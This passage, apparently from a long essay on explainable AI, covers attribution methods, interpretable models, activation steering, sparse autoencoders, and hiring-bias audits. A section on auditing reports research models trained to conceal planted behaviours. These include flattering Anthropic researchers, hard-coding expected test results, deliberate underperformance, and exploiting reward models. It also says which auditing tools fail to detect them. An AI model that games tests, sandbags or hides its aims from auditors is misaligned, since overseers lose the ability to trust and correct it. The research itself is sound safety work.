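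Many counterfactuals can usually explain a single decision, and the company chooses which to disclose. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the company a new kind of power over the applicant. It could choose the most helpful explanation or the one that best serves its own interests. The explanation therefore reflects both the model and the preferences of whoever selected it, and an investigator may find it difficult to separate the two.

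### Choosing a baseline

Attribution scores depend on a similar choice, because they compare a person with a baseline. Ana's and Ben's scores used the average patient as the baseline. The hospital could instead compare Ben with a patient who only just qualifies, perhaps one who spent $8,000 and has four conditions, or with an imaginary patient who spent nothing and has no conditions.

| Ben compared with | Score for spending | Score for conditions | Total difference |
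|---|---|---|---|
| The average patient | −$1,000 | +$1,000 | $0 |
| A patient who just qualifies | −$2,000 | +$500 | −$1,500 |
| A patient with no spending or conditions | +$2,000 | +$2,500 | +$4,500 |

The scores in every row are exact, but with the last baseline, Ben's spending appears to count in his favour, even though it kept him out of the program.

This also happens outside small examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes research in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most inputs' scores, for the same model and the same case. It argues that each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the fault lies with researchers who do not state their baseline or who present one set of scores as the only correct one, rather than with the method. That is a fair defence, but someone still has to choose the question. *Rethinking XAI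 Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline.

A company may get little guidance on how to explain its decisions. American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance that lets a lender compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. An applicant with a modest income could get "income" as a reason under one comparison but not under the other.

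### Inputs that move together

Analysts must also choose what to assume about inputs not yet revealed. In the calculation for Ana and Ben, learning that a patient has five conditions did not change the expected spending of $6,000, but sicker patients tend to spend more. Suppose patients with five conditions spend $8,000 on average, and patients who spend $10,000 have four conditions on average. Revealing Ana's conditions first would then raise her expected prediction by $2,000, to $6,500. Revealing them second would raise it by only $500, because her high spending already suggested that she was ill. Averaging the two increases gives her conditions a score of $1,250 and leaves $1,750 for her spending, instead of the earlier $1,000 and $2,000.

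Lundberg and Lee defined their scores in this second way but allowed programs to treat the inputs as independent to reduce computation. The choice matters when checking for racial bias. The hospital's formula does not contain race, so a method that treats inputs as independent gives race a score of zero. If Black patients spend less on average, a method that accounts for correlations gives race a nonzero score, because knowing a patient's race helps predict the formula's output. The zero correctly shows that the formula does not contain race, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether predictions differ by race. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a researcher who reports a Shapley value without specifying this choice has not fully defined the number.

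Even with these choices settled, repeated calculations may give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation to the random sample of input combinations, the sample of people used for comparison, and the training of the model. Training matters because two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, which is the model multiplicity that Marx and colleagues measured in the COMPAS records. An investigator can reduce the sampling error by running the calculation for longer, but that will not show which of two equally accurate models the company should have used.

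Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, note that different attribution methods often give inconsistent explanations of the same decision. Datta and colleagues warn that whoever controls a model and its explanations can make a discriminatory system look fair.

### What the theorems rule out

The scores have mathematical limits whatever the baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. They proved that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

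In the hospital's simple formula, every extra dollar of spending adds 50 cents to the predicted cost, so a reader can correctly infer from Ana's score of +$2,000 for spending that slightly more spending would raise her prediction. A more flexible model might raise the prediction by $3,000 as spending went from $6,000 to $9,000, then lower it steadily by $1,000 between $9,000 and $11,000. Ana, at $10,000, would then score +$2,500 from the same $6,000 baseline, even though slightly more spending would lower her predicted cost. The score gives the total change in the prediction between the baseline and Ana's spending, so it doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a small change from $10,000.

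The theorem shows only that these methods can fail, and it does not apply to models as simple as the hospital's. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out how slightly higher spending would change Ana's prediction, an investigator can enter $10,100 and read the new prediction. This takes less computation than calculating Shapley values and answers the question directly, but it does not show whether the hospital should have predicted cost.

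*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution can fail to represent very simple functions when just one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together instead. For example, a hospital might give a single score to all its records of how much care a patient has used, but someone would have to decide which inputs belong in the group.

Haufe and colleagues identify a problem that affects the reading of values more directly. An input unrelated to the target can receive a high score because the model uses it to correct a distortion in another input. For example, if men and women do a job equally well but interviewers rate every woman five points too low, a model that predicts performance from the ratings will learn to add five points for women. Its attributions will show that being a woman raises the score, and a rejected man may conclude that the model favours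 women when it is correcting the interviewers' bias. Adding the same five points would be favouritism if the ratings were accurate.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all give weight to suppressors. The common check of removing an important input to see whether the predictions get worse does not help here, because removing gender would make them worse. A method called Pattern handles simple cases better by relating the model's output to one input at a time. In the hiring example, the corrected scores would be the same on average for men and women, so Pattern would give gender no importance. Pattern needs data on many applicants, so an applicant with only her own explanation cannot use it.

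### Models simple enough to read

Many of these difficulties come from trying to explain a model that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for important decisions, designers should build a readable model from the start. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell which.

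An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may instead have used only age and criminal history, in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed. This criticism does not affect ProPublica's separate finding that error rates differed by race, which came from counting COMPAS's mistakes.

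Rudin also raises two practical problems with COMPAS. It ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges may not know this, whereas they would see it at once in a short list of rules. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding it.

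Rudin's three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, despite the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal to bar anyone from using an unreadable model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

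The hospital's model would satisfy any such rule, because it has only two inputs and two weights and anyone can check the calculation. The formula is also more informative than Ben's scores, because it applies to everyone. It shows that $1,000 of spending counts as much as one chronic condition. Ben spent $6,000 less than Ana, so he would need six more conditions than she has to get the same prediction, and a doctor might well object to that.

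But the formula does not show why it was designed this way. Training, rather than a person, set the $1,000 weight for a chronic condition, by finding the weights that best predicted cost. The formula would look the same whether the hospital chose cost after a long debate about need or because the billing department had the figures ready. If the hospital labelled the result "health risk score", a reader could not be sure that the target was cost.

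Weights can mislead in real models too. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model of deaths from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A doctor reading the rule could see that something was wrong, which supports Rudin, but would have to know about the treatment to explain it. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might withhold from asthma patients the treatment that had kept them alive. A weight can also change sign when the list of inputs changes. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

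Haufe and colleagues therefore deny that a simple model can be interpreted from its formula alone. Even if the five points for women in the hiring example came from a two-line formula, a reader would still need to know how the interviewers behaved to interpret the points. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few inputs leaves fewer to investigate. That is a considerable advantage, and a better argument for readable models than the idea that their meaning is obvious.

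### Explanations as hypotheses

Some philosophers think critics ask too much of after-the-fact explanations of models. In *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper, Oh compares these explanations with those that human experts give. Studies have found that experts' attention often does not match the reasons they later report, yet people rely on experts who have a good record. Oh argues that scientists can similarly learn from an imperfect explanation of a model, provided they state its limits and test what it suggests. For example, if a medical model seems to rely on some feature of a patient's blood, biologists can investigate whether that feature is related to the disease.

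Oh restricts this defence to scientific research with models that are open to inspection, and excludes methods that do no better than random guessing. These restrictions greatly limit its use in hiring and lending. A false lead wastes some of a scientist's time, but a rejected applicant who follows one may retrain for the wrong job. Companies also keep many of their models secret. The experts in Oh's comparison earned trust through results that others could check, which is difficult when the only available results are based on the same doubtful target as the model.

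Treating an explanation as a hypothesis is still useful for investigating values. Ben's scores suggest that the hospital's model may rank ill people too low if they spend little. An investigator with medical records could test this as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Ben could not run that test himself because he would need other patients' records.

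## What can be read inside a neural network

Feature scores and counterfactuals are harder to apply to a language model that screens job applications, because it takes in a whole résumé and nobody has listed the facts that might affect its answer. A name or a college can suggest an applicant's race, so the model could respond to race even though no field records it. Researchers who have a copy of the model can look for such responses in its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a text into an answer.

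### Locating a concept

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these lists. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing examples:

1. Write two sets of texts that differ mainly in the concept. To find race, for instance, use the same hiring scenarios with names that suggest Black applicants and with names that suggest white ones.
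2. Run the model on both sets, record the activations h at one layer, and average them within each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction, d = mean(h₁) − mean(h₂).
4. Alter the activations along d while the model processes new texts, and see whether its answers change.

A network can contain information that it does not use. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, can therefore be very accurate and still reveal nothing about the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the example of models that encode properties of language that their task does not require. Researchers can check whether a model uses the information that a probe relies on by deleting it and running the model again. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that the effect of the deletion need not match the probe's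 accuracy.

Alterations can mislead too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. Conversely, deleting a direction may change nothing if the network has another route to the same answer. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a direction that seemed to track how good or bad an outcome was. In a base model, pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's actions, but removing it left the effect of the original cue almost intact. A successful push therefore shows that a direction can influence the model's behavior, but its normal influence may be much smaller.

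*Interpreting Social Respect* (Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell, 2019) was an early attempt to find a normative concept in a network, in this case Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The researchers moved the internal representation of comments towards various concepts and observed whether the toxicity score rose. In the first version of Perspective, it rose for both abusive and harmless comments about LGBTIQ+ people. In the sixth, after the developers had worked on reducing bias, the two kinds of comment had very different effects. Positive statements that LGBTIQ+ people had written about themselves, some at events such as the Sydney Mardi Gras, raised the score moderately in the first version and much less in the sixth. The comparison shows a change that the developers wanted, but the standard of respectful speech came from the people who wrote the statements, not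 from the network.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied these methods to hiring. Earlier experiments had found that language models treat applicants almost equally if the prompt warns against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this remained true under realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The realistic prompts added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

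The gaps in interview rates between groups were about two percentage points or less with simple prompts, but reached 12 points with the realistic ones. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 points to 11. Details about Meta in the prompt produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when the models answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

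Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any justification. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning didn't mention race or gender there either. An applicant who asked one of these models to explain a rejection would have got a plausible answer about qualifications.

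Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of four open models. They took directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios and moved every activation to a neutral point along each direction:

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, h · u measures how far the activation h lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that measure. Suppose texts with white-sounding names average 3 along the race direction and texts with Black-sounding names average 7, so b is 5. The edit sets every applicant's value to 5, whether it was 2 or 6.5, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In early trials, setting the value to 0 instead badly damaged some of the models.

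The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. Even a 2-point gap would give one group 100 more interviews if 5,000 people from each group applied. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In situations without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added an affiliation with either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from the first pair, and the edit reduced that gap using directions found from names and explicit statements. A college also signals prestige and region, but these results make race the most likely explanation for the gap.

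This is good evidence that a sensitive attribute affected the decisions, and much better than a probe could give. It does not explain why the models favoured the groups they did. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but when they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same. The experiment also cannot show who, if anyone, chose the preference. It could have come from the pretraining text, raters who preferred certain answers, or training that overcorrected for the opposite bias. Finding out would require testing the models between training stages, as Bhatia and colleagues did for political stances.

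The preference can also reverse between generations of language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, after sending each of 14 models more than 24,000 paired applications. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour female ones, and the only model that favoured white-sounding names also favoured male ones. An employer that replaces one model with its successor may therefore need a new audit.

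### Searching without a concept in mind

Karvonen and Marks knew to look for race and gender, but nobody would have thought to look for, say, a preference for applicants who write short sentences. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help by listing concepts that a network represents, without anyone having to name them in advance.

They address a difficulty called superposition. A network seems to represent far more concepts than it has numbers in each list, so each number takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in an activation h, turns it into a much longer list z, and tries to rebuild h from z. Its training minimises

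(distance between h and the rebuilt h)² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, so it learns to describe each activation with only a few. Researchers call the entries "features". To label a feature, they usually show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a description. In a separate run, a model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes how Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased its activation until Claude talked only about the bridge and claimed to be it.

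A demonstration like this is easy to overrate. Grindrod notes that steering usually requires pushing a feature to levels it would not normally reach, and often breaks the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main experiments on an open Llama model. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and they had trouble distinguishing features on similar themes.

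Other failures affect the search for values more directly. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for Black applicants might stay inactive on a résumé that mentions Howard University, because a separate Howard feature already carries the information. An auditor who saw the general feature at zero could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the applicant's race. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against assuming that information is absent because a feature is inactive. They also report that some interpretability tests give similar scores to trained networks and networks with random parameters.

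Sparse autoencoders do not always outperform simpler methods. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. The difference between averages scored 84.5 and the autoencoder's version scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. The simple difference is a sensible place to start if an investigator already has a concept in mind, but the case for autoencoders is stronger when the investigator doesn't know what to look for.

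### Linking training data to changes in character

One such surprise was emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made a model hostile on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared its activations before and after training on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

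The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This suggests why training on bad advice led to broader misalignment. GPT-4o had apparently learned to imitate such characters from its pretraining text. Strengthening one of them is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

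The feature's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, although the researchers' behavioural test found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. A developer could treat the rise as an early warning, but if the share of bad data stayed at 5%, it is hard to say whether the rise would reflect a hidden problem or be a false alarm.

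Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it easily, and were comparing a model with itself after a short period of training. Without using any test of misalignment, they found that the relevant features were among the 100 that rose most on the training data, but someone would still have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

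Persona vectors serve a similar purpose without an autoencoder. Researchers instruct a model to be evil and then to be harmless, keep the answers that a judge model rates as successful, and take the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Developers can use the resulting direction to steer a model or to monitor whether new training moves it along that direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such directions in OLMo-3, an open model whose makers publish versions from throughout its training. They found usable directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions could still push the finished assistant towards the trait, although they were far from identical to the later ones.

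Post-training therefore seems to have changed how readily OLMo-3 displays these characters without erasing them. Preference training did most to weaken the evil and sycophantic ones. A similar pattern appeared in a second model, but both models are small by commercial standards.

### Auditors and hidden values

All these studies began with a known concept or problem. To test whether auditors can find a value they know nothing about, researchers plant one in a model and hide it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so their success does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. In a later game, other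 auditors who could only send prompts and read answers (black-box access) failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and tested it on many models instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They trained Llama 3.3 to adopt each behaviour, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. The table gives some of the success rates.

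| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes activations along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

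The three best tools were all black-box and used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. Without this helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools, which use the activations, improved on chat for some of the easier models, but on the hardest group no tool of either kind helped by more than about 2 points.

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. In user sampling, where the model writes users' messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up that clue. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

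Sheshadri and colleagues call this second kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool that surfaces relevant evidence in a separate test may not help an investigator. Agents often did not use helpful tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. They also wasted time on false leads from noisy tools such as honesty steering, which often made models confess to faults they did not have. A human auditor might do better with the same output, but the benchmark did not test this.

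### Later tools and easier targets

Results from later in 2026 changed the ranking. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a small set of extra parameters that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's real lead over black-box methods may be small.

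Steering has also improved. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering with a better honesty direction, applied more gently, found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of attempts on the models trained from documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark. The original honesty steering, which had been worse than using no tool, found it in 35 to 39%. The new version is about as good on these models as the best black-box tool, text completion with a helper, which found it in 83 to 87%. AuditBench's first ranking therefore partly reflected how well each tool was built.

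Another new approach trains a network to describe a model's activations in words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions can reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up. They reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions, but found that training the describing network for longer made it worse at some audits. An auditor can use fluent sentences more easily than a list of features, but may be more likely to believe them when they are wrong.

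Black-box tools do well partly because many models' outputs reveal what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained their decisions truthfully. Prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were faithful, but methods that trace an output back to its inputs did better when explanations were missing or false. The hiring models fall into this second group because their stated reasons never mentioned race.

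Planted values may also be unusually easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but the white-box tools' success still varied greatly with the method. Success was often lower when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how a commercial model might acquire a real one. They got little valid signal from sparse autoencoders. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally. Passing an audit with these tools is therefore weaker evidence about a company's model than a score on AuditBench might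 suggest.

### Values expressed in conversation

An investigator could study how a model behaves with its users instead of examining its activations. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues, all at Anthropic, took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to guide an answer. For example, when a user complains that a job does not match its description, Claude expresses "personal agency" if it suggests reshaping the role and "professional growth" if it suggests learning new skills.

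Another copy of Claude labelled the conversations and found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Many others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in advice on relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when someone wanted harmful content, and it stated its own values more openly in those conversations.

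Anthropic could not have learned this from a list of directions, because it depends on what people ask. The survey also found rare labels such as "dominance", which helped the company find users who had bypassed its safeguards. Questionnaires are a more controlled alternative. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts survey questions to models in 625 different contexts and converts the answers into scores on ten basic human values. Varying the context is sensible because the framing of a question can strongly affect a model's answers. But Huang and colleagues doubt that scales designed for people measure anything meaningful in a language model.

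Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations, and that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness when it classifies its own answers. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time, which could be tact or flattery. A survey of this kind would also have missed the preference in the hiring study, because any single justification would have shown only a concern for qualifications.

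Comparing decisions on paired résumés revealed that preference without access to activations. The internal work added evidence about the cause and a way to reduce the gap that held up across prompts, where written warnings had failed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, internal work also found a signal that was not yet visible in behaviour. Internal evidence is therefore most useful when a model's words are misleading or the behaviour is too rare to catch by sampling. Conversations are the better source for learning which values users encounter.

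### Representing a value and holding it

Under the working definition that Ronge and colleagues adopt, a part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input, and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. The toxic persona feature roughly meets both conditions in the original GPT-4o, which gave no malicious answers to Betley and colleagues' questions. A model needs something like a good grasp of cruelty to recognise abuse or refuse to take part in it, just as a crime novelist needs one to write a convincing murderer. Finding that a model represents a value or a vice is therefore weak evidence that the model has it.

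The label on a feature describes its content but not the attitude the system takes to that content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that someone who finds a negative statement about a group represented in a system still has to ask whether it is a goal, a belief or a supposition. In a hiring model, a representation that a certain group gets fewer interviews might be an accurate record of past practice, or it might be part of what makes the model reject people. The feature would have the same label in both cases, even though they call for different responses.

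The hiring edit illustrates the difference. It removed most of the information about race that the models' later layers were using, but it may have left the models' preference intact, just as a recruiter who prefers one group still has that preference when the names are taken off applications. The gap between applicants shrinks whether or not the preference remains. An investigator who wants to know what the models favour would have to look at how the network uses the race direction, because the preference lies there, and nobody in the study located it.

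The evidence that a model holds a value would be stronger if the representation guided its choices in many situations, without a prompt that calls for it, and if removing the representation changed those choices. Experiments so far provide parts of this evidence. *BACH-V* (2026) found distinct representations of different human values in language models. Strengthening one made a model more likely to see that value in concrete events and decisions, but had no significant effect on how it interpreted the value in the abstract. Understanding a value and applying it therefore seem to be partly separate. Li and colleagues concluded that their direction for good and bad outcomes was related to value, but declined to identify it with a single, stable sense of how well things are going.

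It is also hard to tell a value from a collection of habits. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had 52 planted or related behaviours that all served to get a high score from a reward model. The copy reported 16 of them, compared with 2 without the adapter, but its answers never mentioned aiming for a high score. The adapter may have failed to reveal a goal, or the training may have produced separate habits with no goal behind them. One of the 16 was a behaviour nobody had directly trained, which is some evidence of a broader tendency.

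## What reaches the people affected

Researchers have found hidden preferences in hiring models by submitting thousands of paired applications or by editing the models' activations. A job applicant like Bhaumik sends one application and gets one answer, so she can make use of what a system favours only if someone else works it out and tells her, or if the law lets her demand the information.

### What each party can examine

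Access to a commercial hiring system usually divides roughly like this:

| | Can usually examine | Usually cannot examine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, objective, the model, the designs it rejected | What recruiters do with the scores |
| Employer | Applications, scores, its own decisions | Training data, how the model works |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer or employer agrees to share, often only outputs | Everything else |
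| Applicant | Her own application and its result | Her score, other people's results, the design |

Even the developer may not know that recruiters never open the lowest-rated applications. The employer could compare its results for men and women but may not know what the score was trained to predict.

Applicants are also the people toolmakers think about least. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) points out that many interpretability methods have no stated user and end up making most sense to the people who build them. Many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but only their own developers use the tools. Suresh and colleagues also object to ranking people from novice to expert, because people know different kinds of things. A patient who has missed appointments because there was no bus may know nothing about machine learning,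 but she knows a reason for low medical spending that a data scientist could easily overlook.

*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes a competent candidate, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Nora might learn that Aron, whose CV is very similar, got the job because he had stayed longer with his employer. She could still ask why the designers measured length of employment, which past employees were labelled successful in the training data, and whether a different loss function would have changed the result. Kasirzadeh argues that an explanation of Nora's rejection should include the answers, because other design choices could have led to a different recommendation. Most work on explainable AI leaves these questions out and concentrates on how the algorithm used a person's features.

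### Why one person's explanation cannot show a bias between groups

Suppose Nora gets an accurate explanation: the system accepts anyone who has held one job for at least five years, and her longest job lasted four.

Suppose the employer uses this rule in two cities, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women applying in each. In the first city, 600 of the men and 600 of the women have held a job for five years. In the second, where more women have left work to raise children, only 300 of the women have, compared with 600 of the men. Nora's explanation would be identical in both cities, even though the rule accepts men and women at the same rate in the first and accepts women at half the rate of men in the second.

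The reason is easy to see in symbols. If f(x) is 1 when the system accepts a person with inputs x, and 0 when it does not, the acceptance rate for a group of n people is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ)

Nora's explanation depends on the rule f and on her own inputs, which supply one term of this sum. The other 999 terms can change without affecting her explanation. A more accurate explanation would not help, because the missing information is about other people. Similarly, even if Nora could prove that she would have been good at the job, she would not know whether the system wrongly rejects women more often than men.

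An individual explanation can reveal one kind of discrimination. If the system uses sex as an input and would have accepted Nora had she been a man, a counterfactual explanation could show this, and she would have a strong complaint about her own case. She still would not know how many other women the discrimination affected. She is also unlikely to receive such an explanation. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people judged hiring decisions more unfair when the explanation was openly discriminatory, but noted that real decision-makers would avoid giving one because it would expose them to prosecution.

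Some explanations do include information about other people. Shapley values, for example, can compare Nora with the average applicant. But that average does not separate men from women, and an employer that reports results for each is publishing a group statistic rather than explaining Nora's case. Rejected applicants could also pool their explanations, as members of a union or a class action might, but they would still need information about the people who were accepted, and people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of applicants.

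### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

Experiments on lay people mostly bear this argument out, although they also show that people's reactions depend on more than the information they get. An early study, by Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a simple model on the COMPAS records and asked 160 American online workers to judge its predictions. Each person saw six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the software had been. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

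- how strongly each feature counts in the model as a whole
- what share of the people in each category, such as an age group, reoffended or did not
- which changes to this defendant's details would change the prediction
- how many similar people in the training data had the same outcome as the one predicted

Half the participants saw a model trained on the raw records. The other half saw a model trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. This processing lowered the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Two of each participant's six defendants were borderline cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction.

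On average, participants noticed both problems. They rated the processed model as fairer and gave lower ratings to cases where the prediction depended on race. The two explanation styles that concern a particular defendant made the difference between cases clearer than the two general styles did. The style that lists changes was the most effective because it could show directly that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction.

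But this explanation lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought it was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. A general explanation made people who already trusted machine learning more confident in its fairness.

The experiment also gave participants an unusually good chance of spotting the problem. Race decided the model's prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, but Dodge and colleagues showed every participant two of them. Most real defendants would have received an explanation with no warning about race, even though the model took race into account for all of them.

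Affected people also have no other explanation to compare theirs with. In an earlier study by Binns and colleagues, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), the style of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several styles side by side. People's own results can also affect their judgement of fairness more than evidence about groups does. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants learned an algorithm's error rates for different groups and whether it had decided in their favour. A favourable decision raised their fairness ratings more than similar error rates across groups did. A company that surveys satisfied customers may therefore learn very little about whether its system is fair.

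### When noticing does not lead to fairer decisions

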